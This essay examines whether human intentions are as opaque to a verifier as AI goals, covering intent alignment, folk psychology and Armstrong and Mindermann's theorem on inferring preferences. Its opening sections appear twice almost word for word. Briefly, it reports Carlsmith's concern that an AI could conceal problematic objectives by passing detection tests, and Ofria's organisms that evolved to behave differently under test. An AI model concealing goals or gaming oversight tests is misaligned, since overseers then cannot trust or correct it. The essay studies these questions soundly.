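# Are human intentions as hard to verify as the goals of AI systems?

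## What a verifier must know about the machine and about the person

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. As part of that effort, someone has to work out what a system is trying to do and whether the people it works for want that, either before a company releases it or after it has done damage. This verifier can be an engineer, a regulator, a court or another program. The person or organisation the system acts for is called the principal, a term from economics for someone who delegates a task to an agent.

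Nobody can directly observe the goals of a machine or a person. An agent is legible to the extent that a verifier can establish its goals from the available evidence with well-founded confidence, and opaque to the extent that the verifier cannot. Some conclude that a verifier faces opacity in both the machine and the person. Others think this comparison is overstated, because people constantly interpret one another's intentions and usually succeed.

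### Two readings and a comparison

Alignment here has a narrow meaning, which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined in 2018. An AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Christiano called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from competence. An intent-aligned system can still get things wrong, but by mistake rather than out of malice.

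Behaviour alone does not show what an AI system was trying to do. Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to clear her Friday, and it cancels a medical appointment she had waited months for. It may have been trying to do what she wanted and misjudged what that was, or it may have been trying to produce an empty calendar. To tell which, a verifier has to know both what the system was trying to do and what she wanted, and Kenton and colleagues describe difficulties with both. Researchers have no mathematical account of what it means for an AI system to try to do something, and asking the system is not enough, since nobody knows whether to trust the answer. What the human wants is also hard to define and measure, even in the simplest case of one person.

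In practice, a verifier has to know what a person wants even to check that a system has the goal "do whatever this person wants". In principle, finding that goal in the system would be enough, whatever she wanted. But the verifier has to distinguish it from similar goals, such as "do what wins this person's approval" or "do what most people would want". These lead to different behaviour only where she wants something that she would not approve at a glance, or that most people would not want, and the verifier can't find or score those cases without knowing what she wants.

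An example with invented numbers shows how much reading the person correctly can matter. Suppose a verifier identifies the model's goal correctly 95% of the time and the principal's intention correctly 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. Both readings are then correct in 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of cases. Reading the model perfectly would raise that figure only to 70%. Improving the accuracy of reading the person to 95% instead would raise it to about 90%.

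The condition about many possible goals matters because two wrong readings can cancel. If there are only two possible goals, a verifier who misreads both the system's goal and the principal's will still judge correctly whether they match, which adds 1.5 percentage points to the verifier's accuracy. This rarely happens when there are many possible goals, and a system that is trying to do what its principal wants will then fail the check about a third of the time.

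Wrongly passing a model is probably worse than a false alarm. Suppose a model pursues whatever most people want, and a verifier who knows little about the principal assumes she wants the same. If 70% of principals do, the verifier passes the model in 95% of cases, and in 28.5% of all cases the model it passes has a goal the principal doesn't share. With a perfect instrument for reading the model's goal, that figure rises to 30%. In these cases the verifier mistakenly attributes the model's actual goal to the principal, so examining the model further can't reveal the mistake.

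### The claim that people are opaque too

The verifier's limited knowledge of the machine is the more familiar problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes it as moral hazard, the economic term for the problem that arises when an agent knows or does things its principal cannot observe. With AI, the principal cannot observe the system's internal operations or how it learned. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats information as incomplete on both sides. The person may be unable to tell a good output from a polished but defective one, and the system can misread what the person intended by a prompt.

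Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, come nearest to describing what a verifier must know about the person. They divide delegation into three steps: the principal works out her goals, she conveys them to the agent, and the agent turns them into actions. Misalignment can arise at any step, including the first, which involves no machine. "Our brains are opaque," they write, and human goals are often amorphous, or intuitively clear to their owner but hard to express. People also weigh competing values, and the weights shift, so their behaviour may not fit any utility function (a rule that ranks outcomes by giving each one a number).

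If Korinek and Balwit are right, a principal does not always know her own intentions, so she cannot always check for herself whether an AI system's goals match them. They argue that human goals are hard to determine, but they do not measure how hard, or compare the opacity of people with that of AI systems. Evidence for the stronger claim, that the two are about equally opaque, has to come from elsewhere.

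Großmann (2026) writes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that intentions are not directly observable, and that the word can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence the person expected, or an outcome she would have endorsed. This looseness makes an intention easy to reconstruct afterwards. Unless someone established the intention independently of the outcome, almost any harm can later count as "unintended", and "misalignment" comes to mean whatever went wrong. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000. The system might reasonably have counted as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the day. If Transformers contributed to severe harm decades later, a judge who went by consequences could declare the system misaligned from the start.

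Großmann's remedy is to fix the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what one could have known at the time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, do something similar mathematically by representing a person's intention as a collection of specific requirements. They show how much independent evaluation it takes to get rigorous evidence that a system is aligned across those requirements, but leave open how to choose requirements that faithfully capture the intention. It seems to me that fixing the target in advance generally leaves this question open, even though it makes such evidence possible.

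## What a verifier must know about the machine and about the person

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. As part of this effort, before a company releases a system or after a system has done damage, a verifier has to work out what the system was trying to do and whether its principal wanted that. The verifier can be an engineer, a regulator, a court or another program. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. The term comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent.

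Nobody can observe a goal directly, in a machine or in a person. An agent is legible to the extent that a verifier can establish its goals with well-founded confidence from the available evidence, and opaque to the extent that the verifier cannot. Some people conclude that a verifier faces opacity in both the machine and the person. Others find the comparison overdrawn, because people routinely read one another's intentions and mostly succeed.

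### Two readings and a comparison

Alignment here has the narrow meaning that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave it in 2018. An AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. Christiano called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguish it from competence in *Alignment of Language Agents*. An intent-aligned system can still get things wrong, but by mistake, not out of malice.

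A verifier cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an AI system is trying to do what a person wants. Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to clear her Friday, and it cancels a medical appointment that she had waited months for. It may have been trying to do what she wanted and misjudged what that was, or it may have been trying to produce an empty calendar. To tell which, a verifier has to know both what the system was trying to do and what she wanted, and Kenton and colleagues see difficulties with both. Researchers have no mathematical account of what it means for an AI system to try to do something, and asking the system is not enough, since nobody knows whether to trust the answer. What the human wants is also hard to define and measure, even in the simplest case of a single person.

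In practice, a verifier can't confirm that a system has the goal "do whatever this person wants" without knowing what she wants. In principle, finding that goal in the system would be enough, whatever she wanted. But the verifier has to distinguish it from similar goals, such as "do what wins this person's approval" or "do what most people would want". These lead to different behaviour only where she wants something that she would not approve of at a glance, or that most people would not want. The verifier needs to know what she wants to find those cases and score the system's behaviour in them.

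An example with invented numbers shows how much reading the person correctly can matter. Suppose a verifier reads the model's goal correctly 95% of the time and the principal's intention correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. Both readings are then right 66.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.70). A perfect reading of the model would raise that figure only to 70%. If the verifier instead improved only at reading the person, from 70% to 95%, the figure would rise to about 90%.

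The condition about many possible goals matters because two wrong readings can cancel out. With only two possible goals, a verifier who misreads both the system's goal and the principal's still judges correctly whether they match, which adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a correct verdict. With many possible goals, two wrong readings rarely cancel out, and a system that really is trying to do what its principal wants will fail the check about a third of the time.

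Wrongly passing a model is probably worse than a false alarm. Imagine a model that pursues whatever most people want, and a verifier who knows little about the principal and assumes she wants the same. If 70% of principals do want what most people want, the verifier passes the model in 95% of cases, and in 28.5% of all cases the pass is wrong. With a perfect instrument for measuring the model's goal, wrong passes rise to 30%. Examining the model cannot reveal the verifier's mistake about the principal, because the goal the verifier wrongly attributes to her is the one the model actually has.

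### The claim that people are opaque too

Verifying the machine is the more familiar problem. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes it as moral hazard, the economic term for the trouble that arises when an agent knows or does things that its principal cannot observe. With AI, the principal cannot observe the system's internal operations or how it learned. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats information as incomplete on both sides. The person may be unable to tell a good output from a polished but defective one, and the system can misread what the person intended by a prompt.

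*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) comes nearest to describing what a verifier must know about the person. It divides delegation into three steps: the principal works out her goals, she conveys them to the agent, and the agent turns them into actions. Misalignment can enter at any step, and the first involves no machine. "Our brains are opaque," Korinek and Balwit write, and human goals are often amorphous, or intuitively clear to their owner but hard to express. People also weigh several competing values at once, and the weights shift, so their behaviour may not fit any utility function (a rule that ranks outcomes by giving each one a number).

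If Korinek and Balwit are right, a principal does not always know her own intention, so the problem of determining it can remain even when she does the checking herself. They argue that human goals are hard to determine, but they do not measure how hard, or compare the opacity of people with that of AI systems. The stronger claim, that the two are about equally opaque, needs evidence from elsewhere.

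Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the fact. They are not directly observable, and "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence the person expected, or an outcome she would have endorsed. Unless someone fixed the intention independently of the outcome, almost any harm can later count as "unintended", and "misalignment" comes to mean whatever went wrong. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers contributed to some severe harm decades later, someone judging by consequences could declare the system misaligned from the start.

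Großmann's remedy is to fix the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what a person could have known at the time. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) takes a similar approach mathematically. It represents a person's intention as a collection of specific requirements and establishes how much independent evaluation is needed for rigorous evidence that a system is aligned across them. It leaves open how to choose requirements that faithfully capture the intention. Fixing the target early protects it from hindsight but doesn't ensure that the verifier has chosen the right one.

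### The reply from everyday life

Despite these difficulties, people manage to explain and predict one another's behavior by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. This everyday practice, called folk psychology, is so routine that we notice it only when it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that there are none at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who attributes this desire and these beliefs to him can explain why he has just left the house, predict where he is going, and either meet him there or use his absence to prepare a surprise party.

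The strongest form of the reply rests on what the observer and Steve have in common. They have the same kind of body, so the same things make them hungry, tire them and hurt them. They grew up among people who corrected them for similar offences and praised them for similar achievements. This gives them shared priors, which are assumptions about what people want and how they err that an observer holds before seeing any behaviour. With these priors, the observer can rule out most of the goals that would fit Steve's movements, such as counting paving stones, without having to consider them. They also share a language, in which Steve can express a want far more precisely than he could by acting it out.

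One can also ask him. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* reports a recent suggestion that testimony can be a basic source of knowledge of another person's mental states, alongside the older appeals to analogy and to the best explanation of behaviour. A verifier can put questions to a language model too, and will get fluent answers. The defender of the reply will say that a listener has a lifetime's experience of when and why people are less than truthful, but no comparable experience with machines. On this view, the invented 70% above is too low for people's ordinary wants, the true figure is much nearer 100%, and nearly all the difficulty is in verifying the model's goals.

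The reply requires people's intentions to be readable only where the check depends on reading them. It is less obvious that they are readable there, because shared priors come from situations that many people have been in, while a principal may want an AI system's help with a decision that is unusual, high-stakes or new to her. The two camps disagree mainly about how well the priors carry over to such decisions, which is an empirical question.

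### How one mind might read another

An old philosophical argument holds that we can infer other people's mental states from their similarity to us. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* credits John Stuart Mill with the classic statement of this argument from analogy. Other people are made of the same stuff as I am and behave much as I do, so when they burn themselves and wince, I can infer that they feel pain, as I would. The standard objection is that this generalises from a single case, my own. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* compares it to seeing a box of tissues on the front seat of one car and concluding that two hundred similar cars on the freeway have one too. Defenders answer that one case can be enough if it establishes a causal link between mental states and behaviour.

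Even if the defenders are right, Mill's argument proves less than the reply needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers generally take the problem to be what entitles people to believe that others have inner lives at all, not whether anyone can be sure what is going on in a particular one. Mill's argument may show a verifier that the principal has broadly human wants, but not which of two treatments, jobs or treaties she wants. The argument also suggests why the machine is the harder case, since a language model resembles its reader in its use of language and in little else.

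There are two main accounts of how people read particular mental states. The first is the theory-theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) sets out at length. On this view, people have a tacit theory of the mind and apply it to cases, much as a scientist infers unobservable causes. One of its laws would be that someone who wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide to take that action. Some theorists think children build the theory by testing it against evidence, and others think much of it is innate.

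Simulation theory does without most of the laws. To predict a chess opponent's next move, I imagine having her position and aims, decide what I would do, and attribute that decision to her. I don't need a store of general facts about what makes people tick because, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase, "we just do the ticking for them". Hybrid accounts combine general rules with simulation. Someone who knows that Jimmy is happy when he finds a dollar can apply that rule, but may have to imagine being in his place to notice when the dollar would upset him.

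A verifier need not choose between the accounts, but they point to different weaknesses. A theory misleads an observer who wrongly assumes that other things are equal, or who lacks the background knowledge to apply it. Simulation misleads an observer who makes decisions differently from the other person, or who cannot imagine the situation well enough to start from the right beliefs. Both problems are likely to get worse the more the two people differ.

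### Opaque workings and opaque goals

"Opaque" can also mean that nobody understands how the thing works inside, and much of the argument shifts between this meaning and the one about goals. An observer can easily infer a goal without understanding the mechanism behind it. Korinek and Balwit themselves describe a driver who sees a person walking straight up to a crosswalk. The driver infers that the person means to cross, and this lets her predict far better than if she worked out where the leg movements would take the body over the next few seconds. She doesn't need to know anything about the pedestrian's neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" generalises the point. One can make quick, rough predictions about all sorts of systems by treating them as having beliefs and desires, without knowing the machinery. So when Korinek and Balwit call brains opaque, the literal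 claim is about machinery, and their argument depends on their further remarks about amorphous goals.

A developer can print out every number in a neural network and still not know what the system is trying to do. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that developers set a system's architecture, size and training process, but the resulting system is still in many respects a black box that they explore by experiment. But he adds that mechanistic understanding "isn't the fundamental issue". Someone who had it might still fail to predict an agent whose thinking is much more sophisticated than any human's, because such an agent may consider options that no human would.

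If that is right, it helps the reply, at least for future systems of that kind, since a human verifier and a human principal think at roughly the same level, whatever else divides them. It also suggests caution in two related disputes, over whether officials and algorithms should be held to the same standard of explanation and over what researchers can learn by inspecting a model's internals. Knowledge of the workings is evidence about the goal, possibly very good evidence, but a verifier still has to infer the goal from it.

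### Measuring legibility

To compare people with machines, we need a way to score a reading. Accuracy means little as a score without the base rate, which is how common an answer is in the population. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the guests in a restaurant order the fish. A waiter who predicts "fish" for everyone is right 80% of the time without any insight into individual guests. A second waiter who studies each guest and is right 82% of the time has gained two of the twenty percentage points between the base rate and perfect accuracy, or a tenth of the possible improvement.

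Agreement between observers is easier to measure than accuracy, because nobody has to know the right answer. It is better at revealing errors than at showing that the observers are right. If two waiters disagree about 30% of the guests, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy cannot be above 85%. If they never disagree, they may still be wrong about many guests, for example because both answer "fish" every time. People with the same priors will tend to agree about a stranger whether or not they are right about her, which makes agreement a poor test of the reply in particular.

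A verifier's confidence should also match their accuracy, so that about 80% of the readings they give with 80% confidence are right. A verifier who is often wrong but recognizes when they might be can ask for more evidence or put off the decision, while one who is wrong and certain will do neither. This measure isn't enough on its own either. If 80% of diners order fish, a waiter who predicts fish with 80% confidence at every table meets it perfectly without being able to tell which diners want something else.

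An investigator can learn the right answer about a restaurant order within minutes, but usually has to judge an intention by what the person later says or does. Großmann warns that a report given after the person knows the outcome may be a reconstruction, so a good test records the intention before the outcome.

Readings also fail for different reasons, which a single score does not distinguish. A guest who wants the lobster may say "fish" because her host is paying. She has an intention but conceals it. Carlsmith thinks capable AI systems could have reasons to do the same, since a system with problematic objectives might best serve those objectives by passing the tests meant to detect them. He also describes a case in which something similar happened without any intention. To limit how fast digital organisms replicated in a simulation of evolution, the computer scientist Charles Ofria measured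 each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test. When Ofria randomised the inputs to make the test harder to recognise, they evolved a strategy that let them pass part of the time.

Another guest has not opened the menu. She has no definite intention yet, so the waiter makes no mistake in failing to read one. Korinek and Balwit's amorphous goals are similarly unsettled. Some machines may also fit this case, since Kenton and colleagues think it unclear whether the AI systems of their day had intentions at all. A third guest has decided on the soup and would happily say so, but the waiter misreads her because he loves fish and assumes she does too. Simulation theory helps explain this error, since an observer who uses his own mind as a model for other people's will tend to attribute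 his own preferences to them.

Asking people what they intend is the reply's best resource, but it helps with some of these failures much more than others. It quickly corrects most misreadings. It does little against concealment unless the verifier can check the answer independently. When an intention is unsettled, asking can do harm, because a person asked what she wants will often produce an answer on the spot, and the verifier may take it for a report of an intention she already had.

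## A theorem on inferring goals from behaviour

The reply from everyday life relies heavily on shared priors, as a theorem from machine learning shows. Unless an observer assumes something about what an agent wants or how it errs, even complete knowledge of its behaviour cannot rule out any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goals from watching them act. A version without the appendices appeared in 2018 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

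Programs of this kind usually assume that people always choose the best action or deviate from it only at random. But people also make systematic mistakes. They plan inconsistently over time, forget things, hold false beliefs, and weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A program that treats these mistakes as deliberate choices will infer the wrong goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a program could infer the goals and the mistakes together.

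### One equation with two unknowns

Their set-up has three parts. The agent's policy, π, specifies what it does in every situation. Its reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the agent wants it. Its planner, p, is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's good sense and all its biases.

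An observer sees only the right-hand side, which is a bit like knowing that two numbers add up to ten. The first could be anything, as long as the second makes up the difference.

Suppose a neighbour takes an umbrella on grey mornings, even when a reliable forecast rules out rain, and leaves it at home on clear ones. Most people would say that she wants to stay dry, would rather not carry an umbrella needlessly, and is a little overcautious, perhaps because she got soaked last month. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the two preferences belong to R and the overcaution belongs to p.

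In the theorem, the observer knows the policy perfectly. He could predict what the neighbour will do on every morning of her life, so watching her for longer would add nothing. Asking her why she carries the umbrella doesn't help either, because the policy covers everything she does, including what she would answer. The observer still has to assume something about when and why she tells the truth.

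Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns the policy π whatever reward function it receives. An observer can therefore claim that the neighbour's only wish is to become pope, and nothing she does will contradict this if the observer adds that she is the kind of agent who takes an umbrella on grey mornings whatever she wishes.

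The second half of the theorem starts from the planner. If a planner can produce a policy, then by definition some reward function makes it do so. An observer who assumes the neighbour is perfectly rational will therefore also find a goal that fits the behaviour.

The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. Most of their paper is about a few pairs of planner and reward function, all of which fit the neighbour's behaviour exactly. They call three of these pairs degenerate.

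| Pair | What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading (p, R) | To stay dry and not carry things for nothing | Sensibly, but with too much fear of rain |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward (p_π, 0) | Nothing | She takes the umbrella on grey mornings whatever she wants |
| Greedy planner (p_g, R_π) | To take the umbrella on grey mornings and leave it on clear ones, for its own sake | She always does what she wants most at that moment |
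| Anti-greedy planner (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid doing exactly those things | She always does what she wants least at that moment |
| Reversed pair (−p, −R) | To get wet and to carry things for nothing | She acts as an overcautious person with the opposite wants would |

The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever the neighbour does and 0 to everything else. A greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so with R_π it reproduces her behaviour. The last two rows use the negative of a planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), which is π, because the two minus signs cancel.

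Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully determine a reward function. For example, doubling every reward does not change which action is best, but this ambiguity is harmless because the agent's order of preference stays the same. Another ambiguity disappears once the observer has watched an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe is harmful, and more observation does not remove it.

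Not knowing someone's goals can also lead a helper to serve them badly. Suppose a household robot must either pack the neighbour's umbrella or hide it, and one of these is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If the robot knows nothing about her goals, either choice may leave her 2 points worse off than the other would have. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees less. The general version, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, is that whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which its expected loss is at least half of the worst possible.

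They connect the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. In statistical terms, to calculate how likely the neighbour's behaviour is if she wants to stay dry, we have to average over the ways she might turn that want into action. This requires a prior probability for each planner, which her behaviour cannot supply.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

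Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest explanation that fits, does not lead to the ordinary reading of a person, even though that reading seems much simpler than the strange ones. Scientists routinely use this rule. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and preferring simple curves usually leads to a sensible one.

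They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy, and this takes only a short extra instruction. So a program for any pair that fits the behaviour can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum because one can build each of them by adding a line or two to the policy's program, such as "ignore the reward" or "give one point for whatever the policy does, then pick the action with the most points".

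The ordinary reading has to produce the same behaviour and also record which parts of it are preference and which are error, including how much the neighbour minds wet shoes and how much she overestimates the chance of rain. In a later essay, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues more simply that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information has to come from somewhere other than behaviour.

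Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for the neighbour's policy is 1,000 bits long, a degenerate pair takes 1,020 bits and the ordinary reading takes 1,400. A standard simplicity prior, which halves an explanation's probability for every additional bit, would favour the degenerate pair over the ordinary reading by a factor of 2 to the power of 380.

Predicting something new doesn't favour the ordinary reading over the degenerate ones, because a degenerate reading can be built to make any prediction the ordinary one makes. Suppose the neighbour buys a good raincoat. The ordinary reading suggests that she will start leaving the umbrella at home, and perhaps she does. But we can take whatever method correctly forecast this and add that she wants to do exactly what the method forecasts. The result is a greedy planner with a suitable reward function, and it is only slightly longer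 than the method it copies.

The first theorem and the fact that the degenerate pairs fit the behaviour hold unconditionally, but the claims about length depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the ordinary reading is the single character 0 and every other pair is enormously long. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" one, in which building the degenerate and reversed pairs never adds more than a certain constant to a program's length. Given such a language, they prove that the degenerate pairs are among the shortest that fit and that the reversed pair is about as long as the ordinary one. But they choose the constant by intuition and acknowledge that how to define a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

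The claim that the ordinary reading is much longer than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture (number 9 in the paper), and the arguments for it are informal. One is that a full account of a person's biases would need a lot of detail. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in that person. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and changing the order of survey questions can change what people report about their own values. A reading of the neighbour therefore also contains information about the person making it. Finally, philosophers and economists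 have looked for a simple procedure that extracts a person's goals from her behaviour, and nobody has found one.

A preference for simplicity would not single out the ordinary reading even if Conjecture 9 were false, because that reading would then be only about as short as the degenerate ones. If the conjecture is true, the preference counts heavily against the ordinary reading.

I think the reversed pair is a weaker part of the argument, because two pairs that are "about as long" can still differ enough to matter. If the reversed pair is ten bits longer than the ordinary one, a simplicity prior favours the ordinary reading by about a thousand to one, which most people would consider decisive. The proof limits the difference in length but doesn't establish which pair is shorter, and in a different reasonable language the odds could favour the reversed pair. So simplicity might happen to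 give the right answer here, but that would depend on the choice of language.

Other measures of simplicity do not seem to favour the ordinary reading. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem largely remains when they also count a program's running time. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because the degenerate pairs already include a very short planner or a very short reward function. Requiring the two to be of similar length would exclude the three standard cases, but someone could then use the indifferent planner for the neighbour's weekdays and the greedy one for her weekends.

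### Equal in principle

The proof applies to anything with a policy, including a neighbour or a language model, whether the observer is a person or a machine. The claim that people are as opaque as AI systems is correct here, because without assumptions an observer can infer nothing about the goals of either from their behaviour.

But an observer who makes the right assumptions can find one agent much easier to read than another, even if both would be equally opaque to an observer who assumed nothing. Real observers always assume something. In an early version of the argument, *humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong finds it puzzling that people say so much about one another's desires and lapses of reason. He concludes that they must share priors that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions",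 because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

The theorem also leaves open how much an observer has to assume. *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, another of Armstrong's essays, argues that simple assumptions can single out a complex reward function. If a few modest assumptions are enough, the impossibility is mostly of philosophical interest. If the observer needs thousands, and they have to fit the particular agent, it matters a great deal that people share them with one another and perhaps not with machines.

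### Empathy modules

Armstrong explains the sharing by evolution. Each person H has what he calls an empathy module, E_H, which takes in another person's behaviour and returns an estimate of what that person wants. A prediction module then uses the estimate to forecast what the person will do. Since evolution tends to reuse what it has, the modules differ little from one person to the next. Write h_K for the history of person K's behaviour and ȟ_K for the same history as K knows it from the inside, deliberations included. Armstrong's claim is then

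E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K).

In words, two observers, H and J, reach nearly the same view of what K wants, and K, who has far more evidence, reaches it too. If the neighbour is K, two people across the street both conclude that she is trying to stay dry, and she would agree. *Humans interpreting humans* has even plainer examples. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, you will conclude that he is angry with you, and he will agree. The essay makes this agreement an explicit normative assumption, that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about them.

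This is probably the best explanation of how the theorem can be true even though people successfully infer each other's goals every day. But Armstrong gives no measurements to support this evolutionary story, and agreement among observers is still a poor test of accuracy. Even K's own agreement adds little if her module misses the same things as the observers' modules.

Observers can partly check the goals they infer for K by predicting what K will do. But a correct prediction is weaker evidence for those goals than it seems. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, suggests that people's goals, their understanding of their own rationality and their ways of predicting one another all evolved together. If so, reading someone's goals by empathy would also be the easiest way for a human to predict her, but a different kind of observer might predict her just as well by other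 means.

Armstrong says the modules work well only in typical situations and will start to fail if people alter their own minds arbitrarily or merge with AI systems. The modules also vary somewhat between people and cultures. Americans, for instance, tend to explain behaviour by the actor's character, and Indians more often by the circumstances. Armstrong adds that the explanation is of little use to a machine verifier unless someone can build an empathy module into it. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging another person's rationality to social skills, which feel simple to those who have them but are very hard to write down as an algorithm.

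The first of these limits doesn't show that people become opaque when a decision is unusual, because Armstrong's idea of an unusual case is extreme. He thinks that people in seventh-century China had very alien ways of thinking about society and good behaviour, yet he still counts them as typical compared with the full range of possible minds. By that standard, a patient choosing between two risky operations is about as typical as anyone could be. Only evidence about such decisions can show whether observers infer her intentions correctly.

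Another of Armstrong's ideas comes closer to her situation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes "model splintering", in which the concepts behind someone's goals break down. His example comes from physics, where researchers gave up the ether and had to carry their old results over into a new framework. Something similar could happen to a person who has always wanted to be loyal to her firm if the firm splits into two companies that sue each other. Her colleagues may find her hard to read because her intention is unsettled, and a better empathy module would not help them.

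With machines, the modules produce a different error. People attribute motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market, and *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, also by Armstrong, treats this as a side effect of being able to read other people. If the module attributed motives less readily, it would make fewer mistakes about the weather and more about humans. Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, argues that the chatbot lacks the emotions, the ordinary beliefs and desires, and the interests that standard accounts of empathy require. Parts of that list are disputable, but if Currie is even roughly right, a verifier has little reason to trust her strong sense of what a chatbot wants, because she would have that sense whether or not it was correct.

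### Are goals facts about an agent?

One reader of Armstrong's essays objected that the proof demands too much. The reader argued that values are an approximate description of a person, as files are an approximate description of what is on a computer's disk. Someone who simulated every particle in the computer would not need the concept of files, and an argument like Armstrong's would "prove" that computers don't have any. As a rough working definition, the reader suggested that a person's values are whatever her actual choices serve better than most of the alternatives would.

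This suggestion excludes the zero reward, because if the neighbour wants nothing, no choice serves her better than any other. It also excludes the anti-greedy and reversed pairs, since on those readings she always chooses badly. But the greedy pair easily satisfies it, because taking the umbrella scores 1 and everything else scores 0. So one loose assumption removes most of the strange readings and leaves the one in which she wants to do precisely what she does. I think this is a real success for the objection, but the remaining reading shows why an observer needs further assumptions.

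Another reader, Veedrac, thought that Armstrong should have measured the simplicity of physical people rather than of abstract pairs. The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by only two minus signs, but Armstrong had not ruled out that a person who competently pursues a good outcome is simpler than one who pursues a bad outcome with perfectly reversed competence. It is hard to imagine how a brain of the second kind would develop.

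Armstrong answers that no fact about the world determines which preferences someone has. An observer who attributes preferences to a person is taking a stance towards them. He borrows the idea from Dennett's intentional stance, but Dennett's observer uses it to predict the agent, while Armstrong's wants to know what would satisfy the agent. People take the same stance towards one another so readily that it feels like a fact about the world. In his view, a superintelligent AI that could predict humans perfectly might still conclude that they are fully rational, and it "would not be wrong".

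Whether this answers the objection depends on what Veedrac's two people are. If they are one brain described in two ways, Armstrong is right that we cannot use physical simplicity to choose between the descriptions, because there is only one object to measure. If they are two brains with different wiring that behave alike, one wiring may well be simpler than the other, and simplicity would favour it. Armstrong would reply that somebody has to say which part of the wiring counts as wanting.

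If he is right that preferences are a matter of stance, a verifier has to take the same stance towards the AI system as towards its principal, or she may find a mismatch that she created herself. Suppose a robot copies the neighbour's umbrella habits perfectly. A verifier who interprets the neighbour in the ordinary way and the robot as a greedy planner will conclude that the neighbour wants to stay dry and the robot wants to carry umbrellas, although they behave identically.

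A third, more practical objection comes from a commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, who argues that people learn what wanting is as they learn any other loose concept. A new factory worker hears a colleague say that the big machine is "flooping" again and notices the noise and the slipped belt. After this happens a few times, she can usually recognise flooping herself. On this view, aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" from labelled examples in the same way, though borderline cases would be doubtful. Armstrong replies that objects such as doorknobs exist in the world, whereas motivations are interpretations that observers put on agents.

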